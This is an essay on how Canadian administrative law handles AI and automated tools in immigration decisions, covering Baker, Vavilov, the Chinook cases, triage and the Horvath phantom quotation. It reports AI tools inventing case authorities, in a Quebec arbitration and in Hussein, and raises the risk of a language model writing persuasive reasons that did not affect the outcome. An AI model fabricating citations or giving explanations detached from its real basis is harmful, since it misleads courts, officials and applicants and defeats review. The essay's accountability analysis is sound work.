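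In Baker v. Canada, the officer who refused Mavis Baker's application gave no reasons. Her lawyer obtained the notes of a more junior officer who had reviewed the file, and the Supreme Court of Canada treated those notes as the reasons. The notes gave the impression that the junior officer had held her psychiatric illness and the number of her children against her. The Court found a reasonable apprehension of bias, and held that the duty to act fairly applies to every officer who plays a significant role in a decision, even if someone else signs it.

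So the person who decides does not have to write the reasons. Whether a human has to write them is less clear, and *When AI starts making administrative decisions*, an article by the law firm Torkin Manes, treats this as one of several unresolved questions. The case also shows why records matter. Baker could prove bias because the notes survived. If a program had done the first review and the department had deleted its output, the Court would have seen only a refusal.

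*Vavilov* (2019) sets out how judges review such reasons. An official had cancelled the citizenship certificate of a man born in Toronto to Russian spies. The Supreme Court held that a judge should normally start with the official's reasons and ask whether they are logical and consistent with the law and the evidence. The reasons must respond to the person's main arguments, because that is how officials show they have listened. They must also reflect the stakes, so a refusal that could lead to torture needs a fuller explanation than one that prevents a holiday.

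A language model could write reasons that respond to every argument in file C, which would be better than a standard paragraph. But those reasons might have nothing to do with the result. If one program gives the man an 8 per cent chance and another then writes three pages about his passport, those pages could be persuasive even if the passport didn't affect the score.

People also reach conclusions first and find reasons for them later. Auditors can check software for this more easily than they can check people, using the same kind of paired test that can reveal bias. If an auditor removes the passport from the file and the score stays at 8 per cent, the passport was not the reason for the score.

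This claim is therefore a stronger argument for a good procedure than for a human author. The procedure has to include a test of whether the stated reasons affected the outcome, because a judge cannot tell this from reading them.

### Someone who can answer for the decision

Answering for a decision means explaining it when challenged, taking the blame if it was wrong and having the power to correct it. A minister can do this for a program by explaining its design to Parliament, resigning if it harms people and ordering staff to correct it. Ministers already answer for thousands of visa refusals they never saw, so this might be enough in file A.

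It is less satisfying in file B. A refusal there may be a choice between two lawful answers, and the family could reasonably want somebody to have considered their nine years in Winnipeg before choosing. A minister who approved a program's general policy did not consider this family. This is the best argument for a human decision-maker that does not depend on accuracy, and it applies where an official has discretion. In file C, the man is entitled to the right answer, and he might gladly give up having a person to blame if that gave him a better chance of getting it.

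An officer who spends two minutes on the family's file has hardly considered them either. The argument therefore supports requiring a human officer mainly when that officer has time to make the decision rather than merely sign it.

The law holds the people who decide cases accountable mostly through the reasons they give. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* notes that a rule of deliberative secrecy generally shields officials' internal deliberations from the courts, unless there is reason to think they were unlawful. A refused claimant therefore cannot normally make the member testify about how she reached her decision. Legal accountability is closer to a right to good reasons than the moral argument suggests.

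People whose applications are approved seldom need these protections. An approved visitor has nothing left to argue or appeal, which is one reason software that can only approve applications attracts less criticism. Humanitarian and compassionate relief is a partial exception, because the government must also justify exempting someone from the law to people who followed it.

### Fettering and delegation

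An official who has discretion must consider each case and may not fetter that discretion by treating a guideline as binding. The officer in *Kanthasamy* made much the same mistake with the hardship guidelines. An officer who automatically followed a computer program's recommendation would also be making it, even if the department's manual allowed her to disagree.

Under the rule against unauthorized delegation, an official who is given a decision by Parliament cannot hand it to someone else unless the law allows it. The *Immigration and Refugee Protection Act* lets the minister authorize other people in writing, and officers decide humanitarian and compassionate (H&C) applications under that authority.

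Section 186.1 of the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act allows the minister to use electronic means, including automated systems, to make "a decision or determination" under the Act. Officers may also use an automated system for this if the minister has made it available to them. The section has no exception for humanitarian and compassionate applications or pre-removal risk assessments, so on its plain wording it covers discretionary decisions as well as simple ones. It gives no similar power to members of the Immigration and Refugee Board.

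A lawyer for the family in file B could still argue that section 25 requires the minister, or an officer acting for the minister, to form an opinion about whether their circumstances justify relief. On this reading, section 186.1 changes how the decision is made, but not the duty to consider the family. The government could reply that Parliament put "automated system" and "decision" in the same sentence and must have done so for a reason. The Chinook cases do not settle the question, because an officer made the final decision in each of them. Either way, permission in a statute would not override the Charter right recognized in *Singh*.

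Mondaq's *Delegating To AI* describes a Quebec judgment that annulled an arbitrator's award for unlawful delegation to AI. The arbitrator, a private decision-maker chosen to settle a 2026 dispute over a health care contract, had used AI to write the award. The losing party looked up the authorities he cited and found that each was either invented or attached to an unrelated case. Neither side had relied on them in argument. Justice Sheehan found that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and "abdicated his role of reviewing the result", but said there was nothing inherently objectionable about using a reliable AI tool. Although the case did not concern immigration, it suggests that a judge may infer delegation from mistakes that are blatant enough and central to the decision.

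Judges have also set limits for themselves. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence In Public Decision-making* reports that advisory guidelines from the Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees federally appointed judges, forbid those judges to delegate decisions to a law clerk or a computer program. The Federal Court has promised not to use AI in making judgments without first consulting the public.

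### The Chinook cases

The Federal Court has applied these principles mainly in challenges to Chinook, the spreadsheet tool. The table draws on the surveys by Karas and Asadi and Mondaq.

| Case | Application | Argument or concern about Chinook | What the judge found |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Haghshenas* (2023) | Work permit | AI produced the decision | An officer decided, so the use of AI was irrelevant |
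| *Raja* (2023) | Work permit | Speed prevented a proper assessment | No evidence that the tool caused an omission |
| *Safarian* (2023) | Study permit | Standard wording did not fit the case | The reasons were illogical |
| *Khosravi* (2023) | Study permit | The officer may have seen only part of the application | The officer had not properly considered her study plan |
| *Mehrara* (2024) | Study permit and visitor visa | The tool fettered the officer and left gaps in the record | The reasons did not answer the evidence; the claims about Chinook failed |
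| *Espinoza Cotacachi* (2024) | Open work permit | The officer handed the decision to the tool | The argument was speculation |
| *Pjetracaj* (2025) | Visitor visa | The officer handed the decision to the tool | No evidence that the officer had used it |

In *Haghshenas*, the visa office in Ankara refused a man's application because the officer doubted he would leave Canada. Justice Brown accepted that artificial intelligence (AI) had assembled some of the input, although IRCC says its Chinook tool does not contain any AI. Prehar writes in *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools* that the court had no briefing on how Chinook worked, and that the government's written argument did not rebut the applicant's account. The judge thought the use of AI made no difference, and wrote that setting a decision aside because of it would "elevate process over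 substance".

Taken alone, that remark goes too far, because procedural fairness governs the process of making a decision. Baker won her case partly because the process was biased. But Justice Brown also said that the ordinary tests of fairness and reasonableness still applied, and later judges have left open the possibility that a better-supported challenge could succeed. In *Khosravi*, Justice Grammond did not know whether Chinook had caused the officer's mistakes, but wrote that a decision may well be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer "a truncated vision of the application".

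*Mehrara* is the fullest treatment so far. Fatemah Mehrara, a 38-year-old Iranian with a background in chemical engineering, had run a production business until the pandemic stopped it. She wanted to take a master's degree in management at Royal Roads University before starting another business, and to bring her son while her husband stayed in Iran. An officer refused her application, finding that travelling with her son weakened her ties to Iran and that her study plan did not seem a logical next step.

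In *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024), Justice Battista set the refusal aside because the officer had not explained why taking one close relative with her and leaving another behind would make Mehrara less likely to return, or why her detailed account of her plans was unconvincing. These were ordinary faults in the reasons, so the judge did not need to decide whether software had caused them.

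The judge rejected the argument that Chinook had fettered the officer's discretion. Mehrara's lawyers relied on missing training manuals, on the resemblance between the officer's affidavit and one from another case, and on their own estimate of how little time the officer had spent. He called these concerns speculative. He also refused to drop the long-standing presumption that officials have considered all the evidence before them, but added that it should not be hard for applicants to rebut when the reasons ignore something important.

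That approach helps people with strong evidence that an officer overlooked, but it would help fewer of them if software wrote better refusals. A program could have added two sentences to Mehrara's refusal, mentioning her business and calling her plan unpersuasive. A court would then have found it harder to set the refusal aside, even if the officer had given her plan no more thought.

### The evidence an applicant would need

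In *Espinoza Cotacachi*, an officer refused a woman and her relatives and gave them similar reasons. She argued that he had decided too quickly and simply relied on the Chinook tool. The court thought it natural for the reasons to be similar when the family had filed the same supporting documents. In both this case and *Pjetracaj*, the court called for "clear evidence" that Chinook had made a decision unfair or unreasonable.

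Such an applicant would have to show that an officer used the tool on the file, that the tool hid or distorted something, and that this affected the fairness of the process or the reasons. Officers' notes sometimes show that the tool was used. In Mehrara's case, they recorded that Chinook had assisted with her file. It is much harder to show that the tool hid or distorted something, because IRCC deletes the spreadsheets.

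Justice Battista said the proper way to seek missing material was a motion asking the court to order its production. Mehrara's lawyers had not brought one because there was nothing left to produce. The judge considered the issue anyway and held that the deleted material was not needed in her case. An officer's working notes show what the officer was thinking, which matters little when a judge is reviewing reasons, and the spreadsheet mostly rearranged information from the main database.

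He took the argument about risk indicators more seriously. A prejudiced warning created by data mining and displayed in Chinook could raise concerns about bias. But the notes showed no such warning on Mehrara's file, and the officer testified that she did not know what the indicators were. According to Administrative Law Matters, he also warned that routinely deleting material from Chinook is not best practice and could cause the government trouble in a later case.

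A 2026 tax case may make it harder to get documents produced. Canadian Lawyer reports that the Federal Court of Appeal will order a search for documents only if the request has an "air of reality" supported by direct or circumstantial evidence. An applicant may therefore need some evidence about the tool before a court will help find more. In *AI and accountability*, Karas (2026) similarly complains that applicants have to prove the effect of technology without the information they need to prove it.

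Collecting the evidence also takes a lot of work. William Tao's affidavit for Mehrara ran to 1,105 pages, and the judge gave no weight to the parts he considered legal argument. Prehar adds that the government settled many early Chinook challenges. A settlement usually gives the applicant a new decision, which is what most applicants want, but it produces no ruling that later applicants can rely on.

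Lawyers face stricter rules about their use of AI. In *Hussein* (2025), which Karas describes, counsel relied on a legal research tool that invented cases, and disclosed this only after the court had asked several times. Associate Judge Catharine Moore held that lawyers must declare their use of generative AI and have a human verify the output. Courts usually consider an officer's use of software only if the applicant finds out about it. IRCC disclosed in Kémy Adé's refusal letter that it had used generative AI. Her case could have become the first real test, but the department reopened her file.

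### Why a court may never reach the triage step

In an invented group of 100 visitor applications, the evidence is so evenly balanced that an officer could reasonably approve or refuse each one. Officers who don't know the triage result would refuse 40. Officers who can tell that the software marked the files as complex would refuse those 40 and another 20, so 20 people are denied visas because of the mark.

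A judge who reviewed the 60 refusals one at a time might uphold them all, because each set of reasons fell within the range the law allows. Even with full disclosure, no applicant could show that the triage mark had probably changed the result, because each would have only a one-in-three chance of being among the 20 people refused because of it. An audit that hid the mark from a random half of the officers could easily reveal its effect, but could not identify those 20 people.

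Triage also harms people whom the software sends to a slower queue, and they have no refusal to challenge. They can ask the court to order a decision if the delay becomes unreasonable, but that application concerns the length of the wait, and the government can respond by deciding the file. Nobody sues over an automatic approval, so the court never compares the people approved automatically with those sent to the slower queue.

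Prehar argues that courts should treat triage as an interim decision, since it can settle eligibility for some people and determines what happens to the rest. *Baker* offers some support because it extended the duty of fairness to a junior officer who played a significant role before the final decision. A lawyer could argue that the same duty covers the official who approved the triage rules. A court might also consider whether IRCC followed the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. Government policies are not legally binding, but according to Mondaq, failing to follow them can bear on whether a decision was reasonable.

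Administrative Law Matters concludes that judicial review is a poor way to learn how the government uses technology, and recommends access-to-information requests and changes to the statute. That seems right for effects spread over thousands of files, because a court can correct a bad refusal but lacks the data and staff to monitor a whole queue of applications.

### The phantom quotation in Horvath

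Even an obvious error can be hard to trace. The Refugee Protection Division (RPD) cancelled Dezso Horvath's refugee status partly because of a quotation from a Federal Court judgment that does not exist. Horvath, a former police officer, said he had not known about the harassment charge against him in Hungary and that his old force had invented it in retaliation.

To show that harassment was a serious enough crime, the member quoted the court as saying that Canadian courts had "consistently held" this. According to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence fantôme à la SPR* (2026), the minister's lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that he had noticed the problem but called it a typing error.

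Justice Angus Grant disagreed in his ruling of 3 November 2026. The quotation appeared to settle the main question, yet he could not tell where it came from or what part it had played in the member's thinking. He would have overlooked a missing citation to a real case, and would not have worried much about an accurate paraphrase. The member had also ignored the sentence Horvath received, reportedly 180 hours of community work, which suggests a less serious offence.

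No one in the proceedings raised the use of AI, and Horvath's own lawyer doubts it was involved. The IRB pointed Mach to its ban on AI in members' work, but the ban does not show whether this member followed it.

The judge could set the decision aside without finding the source of the error, so Horvath did not have to prove anything about software. The Board does need to know the source if it wants to prevent the error from happening again. A member who misread a lawyer's submission needs better research habits, while one who secretly used a chatbot has broken the rules. The Board could compare the quotation with the minister's documents and look at earlier drafts of the decision, but it may never find the source if it kept no drafts.

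A false quotation is not a reliable sign of AI, because people misquoted cases long before chatbots existed. Mach (2026), in *Organization's audit of Federal Court decisions finds dozens of inaccurate citations*, reports that an outside audit found such errors in the Federal Court's own judgments, and that its chief justice promised to review them.

False quotations are also easier to detect than most mistakes, because anyone with a legal database can look for the original, but many probably still go unnoticed. Western Standard's *Tax Court judge slams AI-generated fake case law in CRA dispute* cites a study that found 132 Canadian cases over two years in which someone had submitted invented authorities, 108 of them involving people without lawyers. The researchers called the total a minimum, because they could count only citations that a judge or tribunal had caught and mentioned. If a member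 wrongly disbelieved the man in file C, a judge would have no comparable source to check.

### What applicants understand

Most refused visitors never go to court, and many turn to other applicants for an explanation. Das and colleagues at the University of Toronto collected 3,227 Reddit posts from five immigration forums, dating from June 2021 to September 2025, to compare with IRCC's impact assessment. Software grouped the posts into 42 topics, which the researchers then read and interpreted. Three topics, with about 5 per cent of the posts (roughly 160), were specifically about visitor visas.

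The study describes three differences between the official account and applicants' experience. One concerns what applicants know. IRCC reported that its system was not difficult to explain, but people on Reddit were guessing how much money or property an applicant needed. A poster asked, "Is this not enough?" about the 1,500 Canadian dollars a friend had listed in a transit visa application for a layover of about four hours. IRCC had refused the application because it found his finances insufficient for the trip.

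Applicants also discussed whether their passport or the office handling their file would affect the result. The impact assessment covers bias testing for gender but does not substantially address nationality or wealth. Only nine of its 65 questions about risk ask for a long written answer, which leaves little room to explain how the system might treat people from different countries.

Das and colleagues also found that the assessment gave too little weight to waiting and uncertainty. It rated the system's effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her in November, but they had been refused visas once before. She did not know whether to apply again, because she feared another refusal would hurt their chances later.

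The researchers do not claim that the posts are representative of applicants. People who are confused or angry have more reason to post than those whose visas arrived on time, and deleted posts, which may have described the most sensitive cases, are missing. Applicants also rarely mentioned algorithms and had no way of knowing how the software had sorted them. The study is therefore good evidence that some people do not understand their refusals, but only weak evidence that triage is the cause, since officers working without software could have confused them just as much.

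Comparing posts from before and after IRCC extended the system worldwide in January 2022 might help, but the collection covers only about seven months before that date. Researchers could instead compare refusal letters from streams with and without triage, and ask applicants whether they could tell what evidence would have changed the result.

Das and colleagues warn that people who cannot learn the real criteria may shape their applications to fit rumours, which gives officers more to verify. IRCC can write a useful refusal without revealing its triage rules. For example, an officer could have told the transit passenger how much money a four-hour layover required.
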